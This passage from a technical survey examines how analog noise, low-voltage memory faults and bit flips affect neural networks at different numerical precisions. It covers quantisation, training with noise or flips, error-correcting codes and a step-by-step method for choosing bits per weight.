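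The errors have several sources. A conductance is slightly off target when it is written, fluctuates from one reading to the next, and drifts over hours and days. Heat adds noise to the circuits, and optical chips also have shot noise, the random variation in how many photons arrive. The converters round their results, since precise converters need a lot of space and energy.

### The noise margin

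Suppose that a cell can hold L evenly spaced levels over a fixed range, with a distance d between neighbours. A circuit reads the cell and picks the nearest level. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the circuit picks the wrong level whenever the noise exceeds d/2 in either direction. For an inner level, the probability is

2Q(d/2s),

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The lowest and highest levels have a neighbour on only one side, so their probability is half as large.

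The noise in the table is 5% of the range. The last two columns give root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the range, for weights spread evenly over it. The two-level row uses Q(d/2s) because it has no inner levels.

| Levels | Bits per cell | d/2s | Chance of a misreading | Error from rounding the weight | Error from misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.67 | 50% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
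| 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.09% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 29% | Practically none |

Going from 16 levels to 4 makes the spacing between levels five times as wide, and misreadings fall from one in two to about one in 1,200. This gain applies to each cell separately, so it doesn't depend on how many bits the network stores. It also holds at a fixed range, where using fewer bits doesn't help against random flips. Analog noise has a fixed size, so wider spacing can make it too small to shift a value to the next level.

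Noise of 5% is high compared with Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, where the error a day after writing was about 1.6% of the range. With an error of 1.6%, a circuit would misread an inner level about 4% of the time if there were 16 levels, and practically never if there were four.

However, rounding to four widely spaced levels introduces an error of 9.6%, well above the 5% error of a cell that held the exact weight and passed on all the noise. Using fewer levels therefore replaces a random error with a larger fixed one. This can still be worthwhile, because training can adapt a network to a fixed error.

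A designer can also get the wide spacing without giving up precision by splitting each weight over several cells. In the example, a 4-bit weight has a 47% chance of a misreading in one 16-level cell, 0.13% in two four-level cells, and about 3 × 10⁻²³ in four two-level cells. The noise margin therefore depends on the number of bits per cell, not the number per weight. Splitting requires more cells, and misreading the cell that holds the top bits changes the weight more than a slip to the next level in a 16-level cell would.

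### What each extra bit costs

An extra bit over the same range halves the spacing between levels, so the noise has to halve as well. Halving the noise amplitude cuts the noise power to a quarter, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 decibels.

*Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (Garg, Lou and colleagues, 2021) studied a general way to reduce noise by repeating a calculation and averaging the results. Averaging K repetitions divides the noise by √K, so halving the noise takes four repetitions and four times the energy.

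They express noise as an equivalent number of bits, the precision at which rounding would produce an error of the same power:

noise bits = log₂(range / √(12 × noise variance) + 1).

To test the conversion, they ran the image classifier ResNet-50 with simulated thermal noise, then removed the noise and rounded each layer's results to its number of noise bits. At an average of 5.1 bits, accuracy was 73.8% with noise and 73.9% with rounding. The figures were 71.2% and 70.0% at 4.3 bits, and 36.5% and 39.1% at 3.2 bits. Analog noise evidently reduces accuracy about as much as rounding error of the same power.

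Noise bits overstate how many levels a circuit can tell apart. If the noise is equivalent to 4 bits and the cell has 16 levels, half the spacing between levels is √3 times the noise's standard deviation (d/2s = √3), so the circuit misreads an inner level 8% of the time.

The energy needed for an extra bit of precision depends on the design. Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications*, modelled three designs that compute inside ordinary on-chip memory. Raising the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 decibels, equivalent to about one bit, took four times the energy in the design that shares charge between capacitors, but only twice the energy in the other two.

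Their model of the output converter also has two parts. If the signal fills the supply voltage, a conversion to B bits takes about

100 × B + 0.001 × 4ᴮ femtojoules.

Going from 4 bits to 8 roughly doubles the energy, because the first term dominates. The two terms are equal at about 10 bits, and going from 10 to 12 multiplies the energy by almost nine. When the signal is weak, energy starts rising steeply at a lower bit count, because halving the signal's voltage range raises the second term as much as adding a bit does.

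Gonugondla and colleagues estimate that a layer needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 40 decibels to keep a network within 1% of its floating-point accuracy. Four bits correspond to about 24 decibels and are usually enough. More digital precision can't make up for a noisy analog circuit, because the powers of the two errors add. Once the rounding error is 9 decibels below the analog noise, removing it entirely would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by only about half a decibel. In one design, the ratio peaked at 6 or 7 bits per weight, depending on the voltage, because at higher precision the largest weights no longer fit in the available voltage range.

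Layers differ greatly in the precision they need, so using a single precision for the whole chip wastes energy. Garg and colleagues used an algorithm to set the energy for each layer of a trained network without changing the weights. On an optical chip limited by shot noise, ResNet-50 needed 25.4 attojoules per multiplication to keep accuracy within two points when every layer got the same energy. Setting the energy separately for each layer reduced this to 4.5 attojoules, and setting it for each channel within a layer reduced it to 2.8, a saving of 89%. The first few layers and the last needed over ten times as much energy per multiplication as the others. The saving was only 24% for the language model BERT, which has no large layers that need high precision.

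These figures leave out optical losses, data movement and the converters, so the saving on a complete chip would be smaller. The simulations also suggest that a larger network can use less optical energy than a compact one. ResNet-50 reached the same accuracy as the compact classifier MobileNetV2 with 11% less optical energy, despite doing 13.6 times as many multiplications, because it tolerated much more noise in each multiplication. This fits the argument that compact networks have less redundancy to absorb errors.

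### When rounding removes noise and when it adds error

Rounding can remove noise only if the correct result lies on a level known in advance. Suppose all inputs and weights are single bits, 0 or 1. The correct sum for a column is then a whole number, the count of cells where both are 1. A converter that rounds to the nearest whole number restores the exact count as long as the error is below one half.

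The error in a sum grows with the number of conducting cells, though. Gonugondla and colleagues put the variation in current between memory cells at 8% to 25%. At 8%, the sum over four conducting cells has a typical error of 0.16, and rounding gives the wrong count about 0.2% of the time. With 32 conducting cells, the error is 0.45 and the count is wrong 27% of the time. Getting exact sums therefore requires adding only a few cells at a time, which loses much of the speed of analog computing.

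When the numbers have more bits, the converter can't output exact sums. The sum of 128 products of 6-bit numbers can require 19 bits, but Gonugondla and colleagues recommend a converter of at most 8 bits, since most of the remaining bits would only record noise. The converter's levels then no longer match the possible sums, so rounding adds error without removing any.

Rounding the weights before writing them into analog cells has the same limitation. If a cell should hold level 7 and has drifted to 7.3, it contributes 7.3 times its input to the sum. No circuit compares the cell's value with the permitted levels during the calculation, so the noise margin doesn't remove the error.

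### Quantised classifiers under analog noise

In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, presented at the 2025 AccML workshop, Wang, Borras and colleagues directly tested whether quantisation protects against analog noise. They trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in FP32, 8 bits and 4 bits, and added Gaussian noise after every layer. They measured robustness by the midpoint noise level, the standard deviation at which a network has lost half of its accuracy above guessing.

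They quantised the activations with either dynamic scaling, which gives each set of activations its own scale, or constant scaling, which uses one preset scale for all of them. In this table of midpoint noise levels, the constant scale is 2 for LeNet-5 and VGG-11 and 4 for ResNet-18.

| Network | FP32 | 8 bits, dynamic | 4 bits, dynamic | 8 bits, constant | 4 bits, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
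| LeNet-5 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.233 | 0.535 | 0.557 |
| VGG-11 | 0.154 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.222 | 0.230 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.281 | 0.577 | 0.657 |

Every quantised network was less robust than its FP32 version with dynamic scaling, but more robust with these constant scales. The choice of scale therefore determined whether quantisation helped, while going from 8 bits to 4 had mixed effects. At other constant scales, 8 bits sometimes did better than 4. The added robustness sometimes came with a large loss of accuracy. VGG-11's peak accuracy fell from 87.7% to 76.8% at 8 bits and 78.3% at 4, and at a scale of 3 the network collapsed. ResNet-18 lost only about half a point.

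Part of the gain may come from stronger signals. The noise had the same absolute size in every network, and a larger scale allows larger activations, which the noise disturbs less. A real chip can't strengthen its signals indefinitely because its voltage range is limited.

Adding noise during training worked far better than quantisation. It raised the midpoint of the FP32 networks to 2.59 for LeNet-5 and 3.02 for ResNet-18. Quantised networks trained with the same noise reached 2.34 (LeNet-5 at 8 bits) and 2.77 (ResNet-18 at 4 bits), so lower precision gave no further benefit to networks trained with noise.

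### Language models for analog chips

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues at IBM found much the same in language models in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025). They simulated the errors made when writing to a 64-core chip with phase-change memory, in which each cell's conductance depends on how much of its material is crystalline. They tested several versions of Llama 3.2 1B and of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

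| Version | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, chip noise | Points lost, Phi-3-mini | Points lost, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit weights | 70.0 | 62.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Rounded to 4 bits after training | 67.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 | 9.4 |
| Trained with 4-bit rounding | 65.7 | 60.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Trained with noise and clipping | 68.4 | 66.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Rounding the weights after training gave no useful protection, as expected when nothing restores the levels during the calculation. In Phi-3-mini it tripled the loss. The version trained with 4-bit rounding had the same precision but lost only 5.1 points. Büchel and colleagues attribute this to the rounding acting as a kind of noise during training. Precision alone is a poor predictor of how well a model will cope with hardware noise.

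The most robust version, the analog foundation model, learned from 20 billion tokens of text that the original model had generated. During training, the researchers added random noise of 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each channel and clipped extreme weights after every step. Clipping helped more than the noise. The chip stores the largest weight as the highest conductance, so without clipping, a few large weights push all the others down to low conductances, where noise is large relative to the signal. The range of the weights matters for nearly the same reason in digital integers.

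The analog version of Phi-3-mini tolerated both noise and rounding. When Büchel and colleagues rounded it to 4 bits for use on digital hardware, it scored 66.6, almost the same as with analog noise. Training took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs.

Noise can also weaken a model's safeguards. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful prompts without noise and 73% with it, though the second figure varied by about seven points between runs. The analog version's refusal rate fell from 81.5% to 80.7%.

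Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining. They rotate each layer's inputs and weights, much as Liu and Chen did against bit flips, then undo the rotation digitally. The rotation spreads large weights over many cells, so the chip can use more of its conductance range for the other weights. They also subtract each input's average value and add its effect back digitally. They designed the rotations for analog chips because ordinary rotations can concentrate an error that all columns share into a single output.

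In their simulations, the weights could take any value, but noise and drift reduced their effective precision to about 4 bits after a day. With resistive memory and 6-bit converters, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 scored 27.0% unmodified and 72.2% with the method, compared with 74.4% in floating point. Reducing the converters to 4 bits lowered language models' scores by another three points on average. In their reproduction of IBM's test, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% on four benchmarks, close to the analog foundation model's 79.7%. Smaller models recovered less well.

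Another approach keeps the stored weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights to suit the task and the hardware. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) report that this improved two Llama models under several kinds of analog noise.

How a language model generates text also affects how much noise it can tolerate. Diffusion language models start from a masked text and refine it over several rounds, so they don't have to commit to each token as soon as they produce it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as ordinary language models, in tests run partly on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips.

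### One bit per cell

The same resistive cells can also serve as ordinary digital memory, with only two levels per cell. A thin conducting filament forms or breaks inside the cell, and the resistances of the two states usually differ by orders of magnitude. A circuit compares the cell with a threshold and returns 0 or 1. Emonds, Xi and Fröning (2024), in *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that fluctuations during reading are too small to cross the threshold, so they don't change the bit that is read.

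Writing is less reliable because the filament forms differently each time. The resistances of the two states vary and can overlap, and a cell that lands on the wrong side of the threshold holds a flipped bit. Based on published measurements, the researchers considered error rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ plausible. The figure of 8 × 10⁻²⁴ in the noise-margin example is far too low for these cells because their resistances vary much more than a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5% would allow.

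The encoding matters again when errors flip bits. Emonds and colleagues simulated four VGG image classifiers that wrote their activations to resistive memory, and assumed that the weights stayed intact. The smallest network lost half its above-chance accuracy at a bit error rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ in FP16, 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ in FP32 and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ in the 64-bit format FP64. BF16 did exactly as well as FP32, which has twice as many bits but the same number of exponent bits. In INT8, the same loss occurred at a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻³, over 500 times the rate for FP32, and in the larger networks the ratio was about a thousand. The study did not include integers below 8 bits.

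Retraining with noise is the best remedy for analog chips, but it barely helped the floating-point network, raising the tolerable error rate only from 2.20 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.35 × 10⁻⁶. Emonds and colleagues suspect that flipped exponent bits change the numbers too much for training to compensate.

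## Choosing the precision for unreliable hardware

Retraining with noise barely helped the floating-point network that Emonds and colleagues tested, but it works well for integer networks. It lets a designer save energy by running a chip's memory at a voltage low enough to cause errors, which the network learns to tolerate. The designer can then choose the number of bits per weight together with the voltage and the amount of error correction.

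### Energy saved below the safe voltage

Stutz and colleagues calculate the 30% energy saving at p = 1% relative to the lowest voltage at which the measured memory arrays made no errors. If energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, a 30% saving requires a voltage only 16% below that minimum, and a 20% saving requires one 11% below it. These figures cover only memory accesses, so the percentage saving for the whole chip is smaller.

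Because errors rise exponentially as the voltage drops, a network that tolerates more errors can run at only a slightly lower voltage. The binary version of BERT that Gao and colleagues tested with 4-bit activations began to lose accuracy only above p = 5%. But lowering the voltage enough to go from 1% to 5% saves little more energy, because the extra drop is small. A low-voltage chip with binary weights would benefit mainly from reading one bit per weight instead of eight.

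### Training with random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues prepare a network for low voltage by flipping random bits in its weights during training. At each step, the program clips the weights to a limit, quantises them, runs a batch of images through the network and calculates how the weights should change. It then flips each stored bit with probability p, runs the same images through the damaged network and repeats the calculation. It combines the two sets of changes and applies them to a high-precision copy of the weights, which never contains flips.

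Each training step flips a new set of bits, so the network can't learn to work around particular flips. The run without flips keeps accuracy from falling when the hardware makes no errors. The program starts flipping bits only after the network has made some progress, because flips from the beginning can stop it from learning at all. The method roughly doubles the computation for training but adds none when the finished network runs.

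The table gives the error on CIFAR-10. The clipped networks have a separate limit for each layer.

| Training and precision | No flips | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 bits | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| Clipping, 8 bits | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| Clipping and random flips, 8 bits | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |
| Clipping, 4 bits | 4.63% | 6.15% | 7.34% | 8.70% |
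| Clipping and random flips, 4 bits | 4.83% | 5.95% | 6.65% | 7.48% |

Clipping accounts for most of the reduction in classification error at these bit error rates, and training with random bit flips reduces it by up to another 1.2 points. Training with flips helps more at extreme rates. In the earlier version of the work, Stutz and colleagues stored a handwritten-digit classifier in 2 bits per weight and flipped 12.5% of the bits. The classification error was 90% with clipping alone, the same as guessing, and adding random flips during training reduced it to 0.9%.

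The main claim of the later paper is that low voltage saves 20% of the memory energy at 8 bits with an accuracy loss of less than 0.8 points, and 30% at 4 bits with a loss of less than 2 points. Flips at p = 1% reduce the accuracy of the 4-bit network in the table by 1.8 points, but its error is then 2.3 points higher than that of the ordinary 8-bit network without faults.

The larger saving in these figures comes from accepting more errors, not from lower precision permitting a lower voltage. At p = 1%, the 8-bit network also saves 30% per access, and its error is slightly lower.

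Lower precision saves energy more directly, because the chip reads fewer bits. The next table combines the two savings, assuming that energy is proportional to the number of bits read. Each row uses the network with the lowest error under those conditions.

| Design | Energy to read all the weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, safe voltage | 100 | 4.32% |
| 8 bits, p = 1% | 70 | 6.36% |
| 4 bits, safe voltage | 50 | 4.63% |
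| 4 bits, p = 1% | 35 | 6.65% |

Reducing the precision from 8 bits to 4 bits halves the energy use and reduces accuracy by 0.3 points. Lowering the voltage saves 30% of the energy and reduces accuracy by 2 points. A designer who wants to save energy should therefore reduce the precision first and then the voltage. This applies only down to 4 bits, because Stutz and colleagues found that the clean error rose by 1 to 2 points below that.

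The 30% saving may not carry over to harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, an ordinary 8-bit quantiser already added more than 7 points of error at p = 0.001%, and training with random flips had less of an advantage over clipping than on CIFAR-10.

It also assumes that only the weights are in low-voltage memory. On-chip memory often holds the input image and the activations too, and bit flips there do more harm. The 8-bit network trained with flips in its weights had an error of 22.4% when 0.5% of the input bits flipped, and 19.8% when 0.5% of the activation bits did. Stutz and colleagues reduced these errors by adding such flips to training. But a network trained with flips in its weights, inputs and activations had a clean error of 9.16%, about twice the usual figure. It may be better to keep inputs and activations in memory that runs at a safe voltage.

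### Error patterns on real chips

Low-voltage faults persist in the same cells, so a manufacturer could map the faulty cells of each chip and train a network for that map. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on a fixed pattern of faults covering 2.5% of the bits, and its error with that pattern was 7.87%. They then simulated a higher voltage, at which only 1% of the bits were faulty, all of them part of the original pattern. The error rose to 14.14%, presumably because the network depended on the flips that were now missing.

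A network with this property is awkward to use because raising the voltage should always be safe. Clipping reduced the problem, giving an error of 7.41% at a bit error rate of 2.5% and 8.50% at a rate of 1%. But on new random patterns of bit errors covering 2.5% of the bits, even the clipped network had an error of 61.59%, so it would be useless on another chip.

Training with new random flips at every step avoids this. The researchers tested it by taking maps of faulty cells from two real chips and simulating a network stored at various positions in them. On a chip with scattered faults, the best network had an error of 6.14% when about 0.86% of the bits were faulty and 7.58% when 2.75% were. The other chip had faults lined up in columns, which can hit the most significant bits of many weights at once, and most of its flips turned a 0 into a 1. The error on that chip was 5.34% with 0.14%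 of the bits faulty and 7.34% with 1.08%. The clustered faults thus did nearly as much harm at a rate of 1.08% as the scattered ones did at 2.75%, but the network still worked on both chips without having been trained on either.

### Low-voltage main memory

Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019), in *EDEN*, applied the same idea to DRAM, the main memory in most computers. They lowered its voltage and also shortened the wait before each read, which makes the memory faster but less reliable. They retrained existing networks while raising the error rate in small steps, because starting at the full rate sometimes destroyed a network's accuracy. Retraining let the networks tolerate error rates 5 to 10 times higher.

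With less than 1% loss of accuracy, they estimate average DRAM energy savings of 21% on an ordinary processor, 37% on a GPU, and 31% and 32% on two neural-network accelerators. DRAM accounts for 30% to 80% of an accelerator's energy, according to earlier work they cite, so the whole system would save roughly 9% to 26%. These estimates come from simulations based on measured memory errors. In a test on real DRAM, a small image classifier kept its accuracy when the researchers lowered the voltage from 1.35 to about 1.1 volts.

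Precision made almost no difference to the error rate the networks could tolerate. Five of the eight networks tolerated the same rate in FP32 and INT8, between 0.5% and 5%, and the other three tolerated slightly more in FP32. This seems to contradict the many experiments in which FP32 networks failed at far lower rates.

The explanation is a check on every number that the processor reads from memory. Koppula and colleagues recorded the normal range of each network's values. In one network, most weights lie between −5 and 5, but a flipped exponent bit can produce a weight above 10⁸. When a number falls outside the normal range, the memory controller replaces it with zero, which worked better than replacing it with the nearest permitted value. The check takes one clock cycle and raised the tolerable error rate in FP32 from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, before the gain from retraining.

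A range check can therefore give a 32-bit float much of the robustness of an 8-bit integer. The 8-bit integer still saves more energy, since it needs a quarter of the memory traffic and allows about the same reduction in voltage.

When the weak memory cells were clustered along a row, the 4-bit version of ResNet101 did worst of those tested, because using fewer bits per weight puts more neighbouring weights in each damaged row.

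Koppula and colleagues also disagree with Stutz and colleagues about training for a particular device. They found that retraining increased the tolerable error rate more than tenfold if the simulated errors matched the memory well, and hardly at all if the match was poor. But they matched the general distribution of errors, not a fixed list of faulty cells, and a uniformly random distribution best fitted the three memory modules in their main comparison.

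The two groups also target different uses. Mapping a 4 GB module took under four minutes and retraining ResNet101 took ten. That is practical for a few servers, especially since the measured errors stayed stable for days, but a company that ships a million phones would rather train one network for all of them.

### How many bits are worth having

At a fixed range, more bits reduce the rounding error but not the damage from bit flips. Above some precision, which a short calculation can find, flips cause most of the error and adding bits helps little.

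If rounding errors are spread evenly over half a step in either direction, their mean square is the square of the step width, 2R/2ᴮ, divided by 12:

(2R/2ᴮ)² / 12 = (R²/3) × 4⁻ᴮ.

Random flips add about (4/3) × pR², so the total squared error per weight is

(R²/3) × (4⁻ᴮ + 4p).

The two parts are equal when

p = 4⁻⁽ᴮ⁺¹⁾.

The range cancels out because it affects both errors equally. The break-even error rate is about 1.6% at 2 bits, 0.4% at 3 bits, 0.1% at 4 bits and 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 8 bits.

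At an error rate of p = 10⁻³, rounding and bit flips contribute equally to the squared error of a 4-bit network. Moving to 8 bits would double the memory but only halve the total squared error, whereas on perfect hardware it would reduce the error by a factor of 256. A network gets the full benefit of 8 bits only at error rates below about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this rule. At p = 1%, the break-even precision is 2.3 bits, so going from 4 bits to 8 should help little. In the networks trained with random flips, the extra bits lowered the error by just 0.3 points.

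However, the rule is based on squared error rather than accuracy. Training can adapt a network to its rounding errors but not to the particular bit flips of each chip, so the rule may overestimate how many bits are worth using in a network trained at its final precision.

Without such training, 4 bits may be far too few. When Koppula and colleagues quantised trained networks with a simple method, the accuracy of VGG-16 fell from 70.5% at 8 bits to 59.1% at 4, and that of DenseNet201, another ImageNet classifier, fell from 74.6% to 0.3%. At p = 10⁻³, the rule would still give 4 bits for both. Quantisation methods have improved much since 2019, but designers still have to check the clean accuracy of their particular network first.

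The rule is most useful for setting an upper limit on precision, above which extra bits are mostly wasted. Accuracy without hardware noise determines the minimum. The calculation also assumes integers with intact scales and does not account for rare collapses such as those Liu and Chen found in language models.

### Spending the saved bits on error correction

A designer can use the bits saved by quantisation for an error-correcting code. The usual code increases storage by 12.5%, so a protected 7-bit weight takes 7.9 bits, slightly less than an unprotected 8-bit weight.

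A 72-bit word, including its check bits, has 2,556 possible pairs of bits. At low error rates, the fraction of words with two flips, which the code can't correct, is therefore about 2,556 × p². The bit error rate after correction is then about 71 × p². The table gives exact values for independent flips, assuming that the memory leaves words with more than one flip unchanged.

| Error rate before correction | Break-even precision without the code | Error rate after correction | Break-even precision with the code |
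|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3 bits | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 bits |
| 10⁻³ | 4.0 bits | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 bits |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 bits | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 bits |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 bits | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.5 bits |

When bits flip with probability p = 10⁻³, replacing the eighth bit with a code cuts the total squared error by a factor of 12. At about p = 10⁻⁵, flips become so rare that keeping the eighth bit reduces the error more than the code does.

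At low error rates, such a code makes the choice of precision nearly irrelevant to robustness, even for floating-point numbers. By the earlier estimate, Qwen2.5-7B has about 6.5 billion critical bits in BF16. At p = 10⁻⁸, an average of 65 of them would flip without a code, but with one, the chance of any critical bit being wrong would be about 1 in 22,000. If faults don't occur in bursts, the designer can choose the format based on speed, size and clean accuracy.

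The code is much less effective at the error rates of low-voltage memory. Stutz and colleagues calculate that at p = 1%, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more flips, even without counting the check bits. The code only halves the error rate, from 1% to 0.5%, and the chip has to read 12.5% more bits. Reading these extra bits reduces the energy saving from 30% to 21%, before counting the energy that the correction circuit uses. Clipping and training with random flips protect the network better at this rate and need no extra storage.

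### Protecting only the important bits

The top bit of an integer accounts for about three quarters of the expected squared damage, so a designer might protect only that bit. Ma and Bloom compared this with a full code in six small INT8 networks that predict quantities such as house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine. Protecting only the top bit added 2% to the storage, compared with 12.5% for the full code.

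When fewer than 1% of the stored bits were wrong, the full code reduced the extra prediction error to a median of 49% of its unprotected level across the six tasks. The top-bit code reduced it to 64%, achieving about 70% of the full code's improvement with a sixth of the storage. Over the whole range of error rates, up to the point where every bit could be wrong, neither code made a noticeable difference.

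In the measurements, the top bit accounted for 55.5% of the increase in prediction error, a smaller share than the formula predicts. The next bit accounted for 31.6%, and the other six for 12.8%. Protecting the top two bits would cover 87% of the increase and should increase storage by about 3% to 4%, although the researchers didn't test this.

Their own method needs no extra storage. During training, it makes each row of weights follow a smooth pattern, so that a badly corrupted weight stands out. When the network runs, software replaces the suspicious weight with an estimate based on the rest of the row. With this method, the networks could accumulate about twice as many flips before their prediction error rose by 5%, compared with 1.6 times as many with the full code. The method at least doubles the arithmetic, and in one task it raised the error without faults by 12%. The largest network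 had only about 70,000 parameters, so it isn't clear whether the method would work for a language model.

Another option is to change how the bits represent the weights. In two's complement, one flip turns a stored 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight with a longer codeword, chosen so that harmful changes require many flips. In the paper's example, turning 5 into −3 takes seven flips. With this encoding, attackers needed about 7 times as many flips to break 4-bit networks and 12 times as many to break 8-bit ones. The method leaves clean accuracy unchanged and requires no retraining.

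However, the codewords increase memory by 50% to 125%. At 50%, a protected 4-bit weight takes as much space as an unprotected 6-bit one. This overhead may be reasonable against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Against random flips, the usual code adds at most a quarter of that overhead, and sign-magnitude storage and clipping add no memory.

### Lower precision in part of a language model

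A designer can also reduce the precision of only the most vulnerable layers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang and colleagues found that faults in Phi-3.5-mini did the most harm in the layers that compress a block's wide intermediate results back to the model's normal width. They ran these layers in INT8, because quantised integers recovered best from faults in their tests, and left the rest of the model in FP16. They then flipped one bit in an activation while the model computed its first answer token.

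| Test | Precision | No fault | One fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | FP16 | 85.20% | 81.76% |
| ARC | INT8 in one layer type | 84.39% | 83.01% |
| BoolQ | FP16 | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| BoolQ | INT8 in one layer type | 82.93% | 81.74% |

The change helps when a fault occurs and hurts when none does. On ARC, the model gains 1.25 points in runs with a fault and loses 0.81 points in the others. If a fraction f of runs has a fault, average accuracy improves only when

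1.25 × f > 0.81 × (1 − f),

which means that f must exceed 39%. On BoolQ, with a gain of 2.39 points and a loss of 1.07, the threshold is 31%.

Most computers would be taken out of service if a fault hit a third of their calculations. At realistic fault rates, the INT8 layers lower average accuracy, so robustness alone doesn't justify them. They might still be worthwhile for their speed, or with a better quantiser. Huang and colleagues suggest that more advanced methods could reduce the loss of clean accuracy. If that loss were eliminated, the fault rate would no longer have to exceed a threshold before the INT8 layers helped.

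They also tested two ways to detect faults without changing the precision. One puts a checksum on selected matrix multiplications, which make up about 31% of the multiplication work. It recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults. The INT8 layers reduced the accuracy lost to a fault by 60% on ARC and 74% on BoolQ, but they lowered accuracy when there were no faults.

The other method generates the first token twice and starts again if the results differ. It caught 82% of the faults that would have reduced accuracy, and the first token took only 3.4% longer to appear. For faults in calculations, checking the result looks more worthwhile than lowering the precision.

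Both checks would miss a weight that was already wrong in memory, because the original calculation and the check use the same wrong weight. Stored weights therefore still need an error-correcting code, or the network must be trained to tolerate bit flips.

### From a measured error rate to a precision

A designer who knows the hardware's error rate can choose the precision in six steps.

1. Measure the bit error rate at the intended voltage and temperature, on several chips, and note whether the faults cluster. Soft errors accumulate until the system reloads the weights, so multiply their hourly or daily rate by the time between reloads. Ma and Bloom use a rate of 10⁻⁶ per bit per day for low Earth orbit, which gives p = 7 × 10⁻⁶ with weekly reloads. For an airliner, they calculate only 4 × 10⁻⁷ after 10,000 hours without a reload, too little to affect even their unprotected networks.

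2. Find the lowest precision at which the network keeps an acceptable clean accuracy, using the best available quantisation method and retraining if possible.

3. Calculate the break-even precision, log₄(1/p) − 1. If it is below the precision from step 2, extra bits will do little. If it is higher, extra bits may still improve accuracy, but only until rounding no longer affects the network.

4. Decide on error correction. By the squared-error measure, a full code is worth more than an eighth bit between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Near 1%, training with random flips is the better defence. Floating-point networks need a code or a range check at much lower rates than integer networks do.

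5. Choose a narrow range and a safe encoding, and keep the shared scales in protected memory.

6. Inject faults at the measured rate and in the measured pattern, and compare the chosen precision with the next one up and the next one down. Run enough trials to notice rare collapses. If 1,000 trials produce none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

For an image classifier in low-voltage memory at p = 1%, the break-even precision is between 2 and 3 bits, but clean accuracy requires about 4. The designer would therefore use 4 bits with clipping and random flips, which gave an error of 6.65% on CIFAR-10. For a language model in on-chip memory at p = 10⁻⁸, the break-even precision is about 12 bits. In that case, random flips are no reason to choose 4-bit integers over 8-bit ones, so the choice depends on memory, speed and clean accuracy.
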